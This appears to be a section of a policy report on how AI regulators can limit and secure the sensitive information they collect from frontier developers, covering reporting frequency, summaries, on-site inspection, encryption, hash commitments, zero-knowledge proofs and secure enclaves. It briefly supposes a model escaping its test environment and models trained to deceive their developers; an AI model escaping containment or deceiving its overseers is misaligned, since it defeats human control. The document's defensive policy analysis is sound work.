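Like the centre, three trade bodies wrote to the Commerce Department about its proposed reporting rule of 2024: CCIA, which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies; SIIA (2024), which represents software and information businesses; and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). Some of their members would have had to file the reports, so the trade bodies had an interest in lighter reporting requirements.

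| Organisation | How often companies should report | How much they should report | Delivery and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Once or twice a year | Only essential data | A safer channel than email; security rules stated in advance; exemption from records requests |
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | Only records closely tied to national defence | Isolated storage with strict access controls; no reliance on email |
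| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | No request to collect less in each report | Confidential and secure; exemption from records requests |
| Center for Data Innovation | No request | Less for open-source projects | No request |

All three trade bodies said that the government's estimate of 333 hours a year for each company was too low, but none offered its own figure. They argued for fewer reports because of the cost, and none argued that reporting less often would improve security.

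Requiring reports annually instead of quarterly would improve security a little. Fifteen companies would send 15 routine reports a year instead of 60, so an intruder would have fewer to intercept. Stolen information would also tend to be older, because the latest report would be about six months old on average rather than six weeks. But officials would be relying on equally old information, and they need to learn about a dangerous ability much sooner than a thief needs to steal information about it.

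McKernon and colleagues proposed that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They thought quarterly updates would put constant pressure on companies without revealing much more about safety, and that yearly or less frequent updates would leave entries out of date.

Regulators need some information sooner than the rest. Even quarterly reports would be too slow for a newly discovered ability to break into hospital systems, but details such as a company's legal name can be reported once a year. Routine reports could therefore be annual if companies also had to report dangerous abilities and serious incidents promptly. An eavesdropper would learn from an unscheduled report that something had happened, but avoiding the delay is usually more important.

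CCIA's most useful suggestion for security was that the department let companies confirm that a previously reported model or cluster is still in operation, instead of describing it again. A company would send its security description once, followed by one-line confirmations until something changed.

### How much detail they give

A form's design matters more than its length. McKernon and colleagues recommend a minimal registry and suggest how precise most answers should be.

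| Subject | What the developer would report | What the developer could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total number of parameters, within 10 per cent, and the average number in use | Exact figures |
| Computing power | Operations used in all stages of training, within 10 per cent | Exact figures |
| Training data | Number of tokens, within 5 per cent, and types chosen from a list | Sources and copyright status |
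| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, major innovations | Precise configurations |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity; any cloud provider used | Locations and detailed specifications |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, private training data and source code | No stated limit |
| Tests | Methods, scores and attempts that got past safeguards; results for each test item where possible | Tests that the developer did not run |

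The last two rows fit poorly with the aim of a minimal registry. Developers might have to describe their security measures and test results at length, and this is the information an attacker would want most.

A regulator also gains little by leaving out a figure that a reader can calculate from the others. For example, the number of training operations can be estimated from parameters and tokens, at least for a model that uses all its parameters at once. If a company reports parameters within 10 per cent and tokens within 5 per cent, anyone who steals its entry can estimate training operations to within about 16 per cent (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155). Officials should therefore consider what a reader could work out from all the answers together.

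The industry's own requests can conflict in the same way. SIIA wanted reporting strictly limited to necessary data and warned that too much data could make the reports less useful to the government. But it also wanted companies to have room for open-ended explanations, since safety practices keep changing. An explanation can correct a misleading tick-box answer, but it can also reveal details that no official requested, such as a server's name. A word limit on explanations would be a reasonable compromise.

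#### Summaries instead of documents

A summary can give officials the conclusion of a document without its most dangerous contents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an incident report that describes the hazardous use of a model but omits the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

The drawback is that the developer writes the summary and might describe a serious failure as minor or leave out the worst test result. Officials can check for this by comparing a random sample of summaries with the originals.

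Suppose a company files 20 summaries and two of them are misleading. An official who picks five at random and checks them against the original documents has a 45 per cent chance of picking at least one misleading summary. If the company does the same in four reporting rounds, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 91 per cent. The company doesn't know which summaries the official will choose, so it has a reason to write all of them honestly. The official reads only a quarter of the originals and doesn't need to keep any.

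### Reading without copying

Officials can read those originals on the developer's premises. The regulator would then keep only a note of its findings, for example that two inspectors read the security plan on 3 March, found two weaknesses and gave the company until June to fix them. Someone who stole this note would learn that the plan had weaknesses but not what they were, provided the inspectors left the details on the company's computers.

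The visits need not cost much. If two inspectors spent three days at each of 15 companies twice a year, they would use 180 working days, which is less than one full-time employee works in a year. Travel, preparation and follow-up would add to that, but a regulator could afford it for so few companies. It would probably be harder to find inspectors who can understand what they read than to pay for their time.

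The larger drawback of relying on inspection is delay in an emergency. If a model escapes from its test environment on a Saturday night, officials can't wait until they can visit the office where the company keeps its plans. The regulator therefore needs an emergency telephone number and a right to demand particular documents within hours. It would then collect a sensitive document only when an incident made it necessary.

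Inspectors also depend on the company to show them its real plan. The company could prepare a cleaned-up version for the visit, or change the plan afterwards and deny it. If the regulator keeps a cryptographic hash of the plan, it can detect a later change, but the hash can't prove that the original was accurate. To check that, inspectors must compare the plan with the machines and interview the people who run them.

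### Separate recipients for separate subjects

A regulator can reduce the harm from one breach by sending different information to different bodies. Kolt and colleagues suggest that reports on models' hacking abilities might go to a cybersecurity agency and reports on their biological abilities to a biosecurity agency. A thief who broke into one agency would not get the other's files.

Their proposal also includes recipients outside government. It divides reports into three categories:

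| Category | Examples | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods, data, current uses, data-centre locations | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses | Government, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, staff screening | Government, other developers, independent experts |

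Only developers that contribute information would receive any, which would give developers a reason to take part. Kolt and colleagues would remove a developer's name from some reports before sharing them with competitors and experts, though they accept that readers might recognise the developer from its tests. Government bodies with reliable security would get the names.

This arrangement protects trade secrets better than it protects security descriptions. In the cybersecurity examples, other developers and experts would see encryption standards, access controls and arrangements for installing software fixes. If ten developers, three agencies and five experts took part, one company's description could reach 17 others. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing it in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 58 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if only the three agencies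 held it.

Developers need to learn from one another's failures, and a warning about a shared weakness can protect all of them. A notice that describes the weakness and the fix would provide most of the benefit. Developers usually don't need to know exactly how a competitor controls access to its weights.

Separating the subjects has a drawback. One agency might know that a model is exceptionally good at hacking, and another that its developer guards the weights badly. Neither would know that a thief could easily steal a powerful hacking tool, so some official has to be able to connect the two facts.

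#### A clearinghouse

One solution is a clearinghouse, a small government office that receives reports of dangerous AI abilities, judges their urgency and sends them to the agencies that can act. This resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure in cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers learn of the ability.

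For example, a developer might find during training that its model can break into the systems that control power stations. It would tell the clearinghouse, which would alert the cybersecurity agency. The agency would confirm the finding and work with the developer to find and fix the flaws in those systems before the model is released. The clearinghouse wouldn't need the model's architecture, training data or training techniques, because they aren't needed to fix the flaws.

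A single reporting office would be convenient for companies, which would not have to guess which agency was responsible. It would also be a tempting target, because every report would pass through it. The office could limit this risk by keeping only an index of the developer's name, the model, the type of ability and the urgency, while the full report went directly to the specialist agency. An official could still see from the index that the model with strong hacking abilities was also the badly guarded one.

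#### Fear of leaks and under-reporting

A clearinghouse is useful only if companies report to it. Developers are reluctant to report because they fear that the government's weaker security could expose their trade secrets or damage their reputation. SIIA mentioned recent breaches of government-held information in its letter, and CCIA said that better safeguards would build trust between companies and the department. The same concern led two banks to stop sending some information electronically to their regulator after its email breach.

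A legal duty to report reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A company can give vague answers, interpret each question narrowly or discuss its worst results only by telephone. More seriously, Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Officials might never discover this, because there would be no hidden report to find.

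Asking for less can bring in more useful information. A company may be more willing to admit that its model failed a test if it doesn't also have to hand over the method that made it fail. But a company that wants to hide bad results can also use fear of leaks as an excuse. A regulator can make that excuse less believable by asking for little information and protecting it well. Kolt and colleagues propose combining legal protection for companies that report with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

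### Deleting what officials no longer need

Reports pile up even when each one is short. If 15 companies file quarterly and the regulator keeps every report for five years, it will hold 300 reports, compared with 15 if each new report replaces the company's last one.

The right deletion date would vary among these documents. The regulator could delete a security description when a newer one arrives, and the technical details of an incident once users have installed the fix. It could keep the names of models and developers for much longer, because a thief would gain little from them.

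Deleting companies' answers makes it harder for a regulator to study trends and to punish old lies. Suppose a company says in 2027 that only 20 people can copy its weights, and an employee reveals in 2029 that the true number was 200. If the regulator has deleted the answer, it may be unable to prove what the company said. The regulator could avoid this by keeping a short record of the company's claim and requiring the company to keep the original answer for several years.

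Officials also have to delete every copy, including any extracts in emails, backups and the files of other agencies. US federal agencies generally can't destroy records without a schedule approved by the National Archives, so the Commerce Department would need to set its deletion dates in advance. None of the four comment letters asked it to set deletion dates.

### One question at three levels of detail

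Most of these choices come up when a regulator asks a developer how it protects its model weights. The developer could answer with a security level, an independent assessor's certificate or a full description of its security architecture.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the US research institute RAND, contains the best-known scale of security levels. It defines five levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop, and gives rough estimates of what such attackers could spend on a single operation.

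| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
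| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets grow by a factor of 10 or 100 at each step, so the difference between SL4 and SL5 is far larger than that between SL1 and SL2. McKernon and colleagues recommend that governments adopt a standard framework for AI security and name RAND's levels as one candidate. Google DeepMind has since used them in its safety framework to state how well it should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

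A regulator could ask the developer to state only its security level, and the developer might answer, "We protect the weights of this model at SL3." Officials can compare that level with the model's abilities, and may decide that SL3 is too low for a model that could help a state attack power stations. They can't tell from the answer whether the claim is true. A thief who saw the answers would learn which companies claim the weakest protection, which helps in choosing a target but not in breaking in.

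An independent assessor writes a certificate stating that in May it examined the systems holding the weights, that they met SL3 with two exceptions, and that the company must correct these by 30 September. The regulator learns that someone has checked the claim, which systems the check covered and when it needs repeating. A thief who reads the certificate learns who the assessor is and could try to steal the full findings from them. The thief also learns that two weaknesses may stay open until 30 September, so the certificate should not describe them.

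If the regulator asks for the full security architecture, the developer sends network diagrams, software versions, staff roles, alarm arrangements and the results of recent test attacks. Officials can then look for mistakes that the assessor missed and see whether several companies depend on the same supplier. But anyone who steals these documents learns how the defences are arranged and which parts failed the latest test.

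In the earlier hypothetical calculation, keeping a full security description on file added 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk that a thief steals the weights. Suppose that reading the stated level raises the thief's chance from 2 to only 2.1 per cent, and reading the certificate raises it to 2.2 per cent. With the same 5 per cent chance that the regulator loses its file, the stated level would add 0.005 points and the certificate 0.01, so keeping the full description on file would add 40 times as much risk as keeping the certificate.

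The certificate is usually the best document to file, and inspectors who doubt it can read the architecture on the company's premises. But a certificate that gives only one overall security level can hide weaknesses. A company might have excellent encryption but careless background checks, which an insider could exploit. The certificate should therefore give separate results for a few broad areas, such as staff, buildings and networks.

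Certificates are also less reliable at the highest security levels. An assessor can hire ten skilled people to attack a company for several months, which is a fair test of SL3. A similar test of SL5 would need 1,000 people with a state's powers, whom nobody can hire, so a certificate at that level would rest largely on judgment.

### From the 2024 proposals to later laws

Lawmakers later used many of the ideas in the 2024 proposals, though the laws don't show whether their drafters took them from these papers. The EU has gone furthest in requiring minimisation by law, since Article 78 of the AI Act limits authorities to strictly necessary data. The Act also leaves much of the technical documentation with developers until officials request it. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, similar to the public search page that McKernon and colleagues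 wanted alongside a confidential registry.

US state laws combine these ideas with others. California's SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use, not the underlying assessments. But it also requires large developers to publish their approach to securing the weights of unreleased models, and it doesn't specify how much detail to give. One company could describe the attackers it prepares for while another gives only general assurances. Illinois relies on auditors who work under the developer's security rules, so most of the evidence can stay with the company.

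The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to RAND's approach. Companies that sign it must define a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. Officials can then consider whether the goal suits the model before they request any diagrams.

### The case for fuller reports

A regulator that asks companies for little information may end up believing whatever they tell it. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology thoroughly and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. They argue that officials can't assess an AI model's risks for themselves without similar information. They cite early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address foundation models.

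Relying on outside assessors can also weaken a regulator over time. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run registries themselves, partly so that officials gain technical skill from the work. They cite the US aviation regulator, which let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. After a series of failures and crashes, investigators found shortcomings in that process. If an AI regulator's staff read only certificates, they might not recognise a faulty one.

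These are strong reasons to give officials wide access to information, but weaker reasons to let them keep copies. An aviation inspector learns about an engine by examining it and doesn't need to take it away. AI inspectors could gain the same expertise by working through a developer's evidence on site.

Longer reports aren't necessarily more truthful. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. If regulators had demanded more results from those tests, the extra results would have been just as misleading. Researchers helped to expose the deception by measuring emissions on the road. Similarly, an AI regulator that doubts a company's test results would learn more by repeating a few of the tests than by collecting the company's records of all of them.

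Detailed records are more useful than short summaries when officials don't yet know what to look for. Suppose investigators discover in 2028 that a training technique common in 2027 makes models more likely to deceive their developers. They could quickly find the affected models if they had detailed records from every company, but with only summaries they would have to ask each developer, and some might have lost their records or gone out of business. Requiring developers to keep their records for a fixed period, and to hand them over if they close, would reduce this problem, but the search would still be slower.

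## Protecting the information that is collected

Even a regulator that asks for little information will hold some documents that thieves want, such as an incident report from a developer whose model escaped from a test environment. The report has a two-page summary and a technical annex that describes the flaw, the commands the model used and the weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. Officials receive, store, read and eventually delete the report.

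No single control protects the annex throughout, because outside hackers, dishonest officials and careless ones reach it in different ways.

| Control | Who it stops | Who can still get the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, encrypted upload | Eavesdroppers; people posing as the developer | Someone already inside the sender's or recipient's computer |
| Separate stores with separate keys | A thief who copies the database | An intruder using an authorised reader's account |
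| Offline storage | Remote hackers | An insider, or malware carried in on a drive |
| Access by need, with logs | Curious colleagues; a thief who needs months | A permitted reader who copies it once |
| Staff vetting | Applicants with known ties to a rival or a foreign state | An employee whom a spy recruits later |
| Prompt notice of a breach | A thief who is slow to use what they stole | A thief who attacks within hours |
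| Verified deletion | Anyone who breaks in afterwards | Anyone who copied it earlier |

### Receiving the report

Email is a poor way to send the annex. Mail servers usually encrypt messages in transit, but the servers can still read them, and copies can stay in the sender's and recipient's mailboxes for years. The Commerce Department would have received its quarterly AI notices by email.

The EU's AI Office has a better system, a platform called EU SEND. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers must use it to submit serious-incident reports, safety frameworks and notices that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission's *EU SEND* page describes how the platform works for its competition department, which also uses it. There, the platform encrypts messages, requires a second login step, makes transfers traceable and computes a checksum,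 a short code that changes if the file does.

A checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who alters a file in transit may be able to replace the checksum too. A digital signature prevents this because nobody can sign the altered file without the sender's private key. The European Commission's procedural regulation requires a qualified electronic signature, for which a certified provider checks the signer's identity. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

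The regulation also treats a document as not received if it contains malware. This protects officials' computers, but it could also keep out our developer's annex, which might include the code that the model used in its attack. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow time to fix it. It would be quicker to agree in advance to send such samples separately, to an isolated computer.

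Large submissions also need another route. The competition department accepts up to 4 gigabytes at a time and suggests splitting anything larger or sending it on a DVD, USB stick or hard drive. A model with 800 gigabytes of weights would take 200 transmissions at that limit, so a drive would be the better choice. But drives can get lost. In 2007 the British tax authority posted two unencrypted discs containing details of 25 million people, and they never arrived. If the sender encrypts the drive and delivers the key separately, whoever finds a lost drive can't read it.

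The AI Office still uses email for some business. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists an email address as the contact for developers who need to notify the Office of a systemic-risk model. The Commission says companies that build products on someone else's model also send their signed complaint forms by email. Such a complaint could describe a model's flaw as precisely as the developer's own report.

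California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes incident reports through a portal that its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes as secure. The page does not explain how the office encrypts, stores or deletes the reports. Members of the public can use the portal as well as developers, so the office must open files from strangers, some of whom may send malware. It would be safer to open those files on computers that do not hold developers' confidential risk summaries.

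### The AI Office's whistleblower channel

The AI Office's best-documented system for receiving information takes reports from individuals rather than companies. Since November 2025, employees and others with a professional connection to AI developers have been able to report violations anonymously and attach documents. They can also answer officials' questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

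*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2025) gives a web address for the tool that belongs to Integrity Line, a commercial platform made by EQS Group. EQS Group says it encrypts every report with a pair of 2,048-bit keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The company says on its *Security* page that it can never read its customers' reports. If so, a thief who copied its database would get only scrambled text.

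An attacker who controlled the vendor's web page, where the whistleblower types the report, could alter the page's code to copy the words before encrypting them. Encryption also can't protect someone who uses a laptop that their employer monitors, or who attaches a document that only four people had.

The vendor also relies on other companies to store the information. According to a verification report from the EU Cloud Code of Conduct (2026), customers can choose to have the platform run on Amazon's cloud in the EU or on private clouds in Germany, France or Switzerland. A specialist may still build a safer inbox than a small regulatory office could, if only the office holds the private key.

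The EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel has stricter controls on staff than most regulators publish. Three dedicated officials receive all reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before giving identifying details to third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, gave limited advice on the channel's policies and says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

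Encryption that protects reports today may also fail later. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break 2,048-bit RSA, the type of encryption that EQS describes, and a 2024 NIST draft would end approval of 2,048-bit RSA for US government use after 2035. A spy agency could copy encrypted reports now and decrypt them once such a computer exists. An incident annex would be nearly worthless by then, but exposing a whistleblower's name could still ruin their career.

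### Storing it

Officials can encrypt the annex with its own key and keep that key in a separate device that never releases it. The device verifies the user's identity before decrypting the file. An intruder who copies the whole database then cannot read any of the 15 companies' files. Roughly the same method protected CISA's chemical plans in 2024. But someone who takes over an analyst's account can read whatever that analyst can, so an analyst who works on three companies should have access only to those companies' files.

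For the worst material, the regulator can split a key between officials. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of three officials gets one other point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. (Real systems do this with whole-number arithmetic instead of a drawing.)

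Access to a file can be split among three officials so that any two can open it together but none can open it alone. If each official has an independent 2 per cent chance of turning dishonest, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.12 per cent. If each could open the file alone, one dishonest official would be enough, and the chance of having at least one would be 5.9 per cent. The split also lets two officials recover the file when the third is ill or loses their share.

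The annex could also go on a computer that has never been online, while the summary stays on the office network. Attacking an offline computer takes far more preparation than sending a phishing email, and somebody has to carry the stolen data out. Such attacks are still possible. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, probably reached Iran's isolated centrifuge controls on a USB stick.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, holds a lot of sensitive material, but the public knows little about how it is stored. The institute says Anthropic and OpenAI have given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In July 2026 it described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations, such as a storage folder that anyone can open. That is good practice, but these announcements do not explain where the institute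 keeps developers' secrets or when staff delete them.

### Reading it

Access by need means that an official may open a particular file for a particular task, and loses that permission when the task ends. California's SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary" precautions with reports on internal use of models. The office must limit the reports to staff who need them and prevent unauthorised access, but it can choose the technical measures.

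The office's structure makes those precautions important. The portal is linked from the web pages of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the statute on FindLaw requires to coordinate information sharing with federal and local agencies, utilities, universities and others. Nothing suggests that all these bodies can read AI reports, but a center that exists to spread warnings quickly needs a firm technical barrier around the files it should not spread. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues said in November 2026 that the choice of how to triage incident information was among those that would shape California's system.

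The state's wider security record gives limited reassurance. The California State Auditor's *Report 2021-602* found that the state's technology department had not yet fully assessed the security of the 108 bodies it oversaw. That finding is several years old and is not specifically about the AI portal.

Vetting and access rules both failed in the case of Jack Teixeira, a US Air National Guard technician with a Top Secret clearance who posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job and told him to stop, but he kept his access. Access logs help only if someone reads them and acts on them, and they should be kept on a system that the people being logged cannot alter.

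The Commission's July 2026 regulation lets it order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's examination of a model. Officials may need this power because logs can reveal their test questions. But without those logs, the developer loses one way of noticing that a thief is using the Commission's account. The Commission could keep its own log of every login and query, and show the developer the times and volumes but not the questions.

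People outside the Commission who read the information need controls too. Before appointing an expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must assess the expert's security protocols, and it may end the appointment if the expert fails to maintain adequate protection. The Commission can also choose whether outside advisers to a company facing a fine read other companies' unredacted files electronically or at the Commission's premises. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade body, objected that the draft rules gave outsiders overly broad access. For security descriptions, reading at the premises would address much of that objection, because the advisers could not take the files away.

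No common standard yet covers such arrangements for model testing. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), says the risks of outside access "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

### Reporting a breach and deleting the file

If an intruder gets the annex, the developer needs to know at once which weaknesses to repair first. The regulator can tell the developer this only if the logs record which files the intruder opened. Officials should also have a telephone number for the developer's security team, because an intruder reading the regulator's email would see a warning sent that way.

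EU institutions must normally report a breach of personal data to their data-protection supervisor within 72 hours. The Commission's July 2026 regulation sets no such deadline for telling a developer that someone has stolen its files. If officials sent a short first notice within a day, before they were sure what the intruder took, the developer could start changing its defences.

Backups make the annex harder to delete because they create more copies of it. If the annex is encrypted with its own key, the regulator can destroy that key and make every encrypted copy unreadable, including one that a thief took earlier without the key. To verify the deletion, a second official can restore an old backup and try to open the file. That official should also search staff mailboxes for distinctive sentences from the annex, since destroying the key does not affect text that someone pasted into an email.

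### Classification

A government can go further and classify the annex. In the United States, the usual levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, depending on how much disclosure would damage national security. Readers need a security clearance and a reason to see the document. They must read it in approved rooms or on networks separate from the public internet, and they can go to prison for leaking it. Properly classified documents also have their own exemption from the federal records law, so officials don't have to show that the information is commercial.

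Classification mostly hinders the people who could repair the damage. A security clearance can take months, and foreign nationals generally can't get one, which excludes many AI engineers. If officials learned from a classified source that the developer's flaw was also in a competitor's software, they could not simply email the competitor's security team. Intelligence agencies partly solve this by producing an unclassified version for wider use, but one person must write it and another must approve it.

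Classification also reduces the risk only from the government's copy of a document. Under US rules, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer's original security plan normally stays unclassified on the developer's own computers, even if officials store a copy in a vault.

Classification is most useful for material that officials create themselves, such as a combined analysis of all the developers' weaknesses, or test questions based on real weapons. It works badly for urgent warnings. *Secure AI infrastructure*, a recent British government call for information about protecting AI systems, asks companies for unclassified, high-level replies.

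### Hash commitments

A regulator can sometimes hold developers to a document that it has never stored. Suppose a developer has written a 60-page security plan, and officials want to be able to check next year that it hasn't changed. They can use a hash commitment:

1. The developer generates a random number of 256 bits and joins it to the plan.
2. It puts the result through a hash function such as SHA-256, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a code of 256 bits.
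3. It files the code with the regulator and keeps the plan and the random number.
4. A year later, an inspector visits the developer, joins the same number to the plan, runs the formula again and compares the codes.

If anyone has changed even a comma, the codes will not match. To cheat, the developer would have to find two versions of the plan with the same code, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best known general method. Someone who steals the code learns nothing about the plan.

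The random number matters most for short answers. Suppose the regulator asked whether a model had ever escaped from a test, and the developer filed a hash of the word "yes" alone. A thief could hash "yes" and "no" and see which hash matched. If the regulator asked how many employees can copy the weights, a laptop could try every number up to 1,000 in well under a second. With the random number added, the thief would also have to guess that number from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷.

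The same method works for a large set of test records. A developer with 1,024 records can hash each one with its own random number, then join the resulting codes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 512 codes. After ten rounds of pairing, one code remains, and the developer files it. An inspector can then pick any record and check it with only its random number and ten other codes. The developer cannot rewrite a record after learning which ones the inspector picked.

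A commitment shows that a document hasn't changed since the commitment was made, but not that the document was accurate. A dishonest developer could file a valid hash of a plan that describes guards who don't exist. It could also file hashes of two different plans and later produce whichever suited it, so the regulator should accept only one hash for each subject and date. If a developer loses the document or the random number used to make the hash, the regulator should treat the loss as a missing record, with the same penalty.

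Regulators could adopt hash commitments now, because the software is free and standard. The commitments suit security plans and raw test logs, which officials rarely need urgently, but would be no use for the incident summary, which officials must be able to read the day it arrives.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without showing them the data behind it. In a common illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. A friend wants to prove that they differ without revealing which is which. She puts the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and he says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and would be right about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

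An AI developer could use the same principle to prove a test result. It would first file a commitment to its model weights, then prove that the model with those weights produced the stated answers to a stated set of questions. The regulator would see the questions, the answers and the proof, but not the weights.

Such proofs would be useless if checking them meant repeating the whole calculation. A language model's calculation consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the results can be checked with much less work. Multiplying two tables of 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns directly takes about 5 × 10¹¹ multiplications. A checker can instead multiply both the tables and the claimed answer by one random column of numbers and compare the results. This takes about 2 × 10⁸ multiplications and would almost certainly expose a wrong answer. Proof systems for AI build on such shortcuts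 and use commitments to keep the tables secret.

Most of the computation goes into making the proof. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 400 billion weights would need almost eight hours for each pass. A test of 1,000 answers, with one pass to check each, would take one machine of the same speed about 320 days. Using more machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) was up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system, but proving frontier models would still take a lot of computation.

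The proofs can also have flaws. Most systems replace the checker's random choices with the output of a hash function, so the developer can produce the proof alone. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that this can fail for one widely studied type of proof. They built programs for which a dishonest developer could produce a valid-looking proof of a false result. The attack requires the developer to design the program, so a regulator should write the test program itself or send its own random choices.

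Even a sound proof covers only the model that the developer committed to, and customers might be using a different one. Most of these systems work in whole numbers, so the developer must convert its model first, and the converted version may give slightly different answers.

For now, a regulator could use zero-knowledge proofs for simple claims about numbers. For example, a company could commit to its total training computation and prove that it was below 10²⁶ operations without revealing the figure. Existing methods do this in well under a second. But a company willing to lie could commit to a false total. Also, for most developers, the exact figure isn't secret enough to justify the effort.

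### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's administrator cannot read it. A developer that won't release its model's weights can send them to the enclave, and a government that won't release its test questions can do the same. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the result.

Both sides agree on the test program. When the enclave starts, the chip produces an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the loaded program. Each side checks that the hash matches the agreed program before sending its encrypted material. The program decrypts the weights and the questions inside the enclave, calculates a score and then erases both.

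The agreed program must also limit its output. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information. Even if a dishonest tester used 1,000 such scores to secretly extract parts of the model, they would get just over a kilobyte of its 800 gigabytes. If the program released full answers instead, those answers could contain dangerous instructions.

Enclaves need far less computing time than zero-knowledge proofs. Chrapek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights in enclaves on ordinary processors, which reduced throughput by less than 10 per cent. On Nvidia's H100, a chip made for AI, the reduction was 4 to 8 per cent.

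Published trials have used models well short of the frontier. OpenMined, a non-profit, tried the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of the secret model and public biology questions in place of the secret test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave. The trials show that the procedure works, but a frontier model spread over many chips is harder to protect because data passing between the chips must also be encrypted. The British call for information invites replies from specialists in both enclaves and cryptographic verification, so officials appear to be still gathering options.

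The main weakness is physical access. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel chips use to sign attestations, and took other signing keys from software running inside a machine protected by AMD's technology. They also showed that an attacker could fake the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks.

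Who has to trust whom depends on where the machine running the test is located. A dishonest developer could read the secret questions or forge the result if the machine is in its own data centre, and a dishonest official could steal the weights if it is in a government building. Inspectors from both sides could instead seal the machine at a third site and watch it during the test, which would make physical tampering hard to hide.

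A regulator could start using enclaves this way now if the model fits on one server and the regulator could tolerate its questions leaking. For an unreleased frontier model, it is still better for examiners to work on the developer's premises, with an enclave as an extra barrier.
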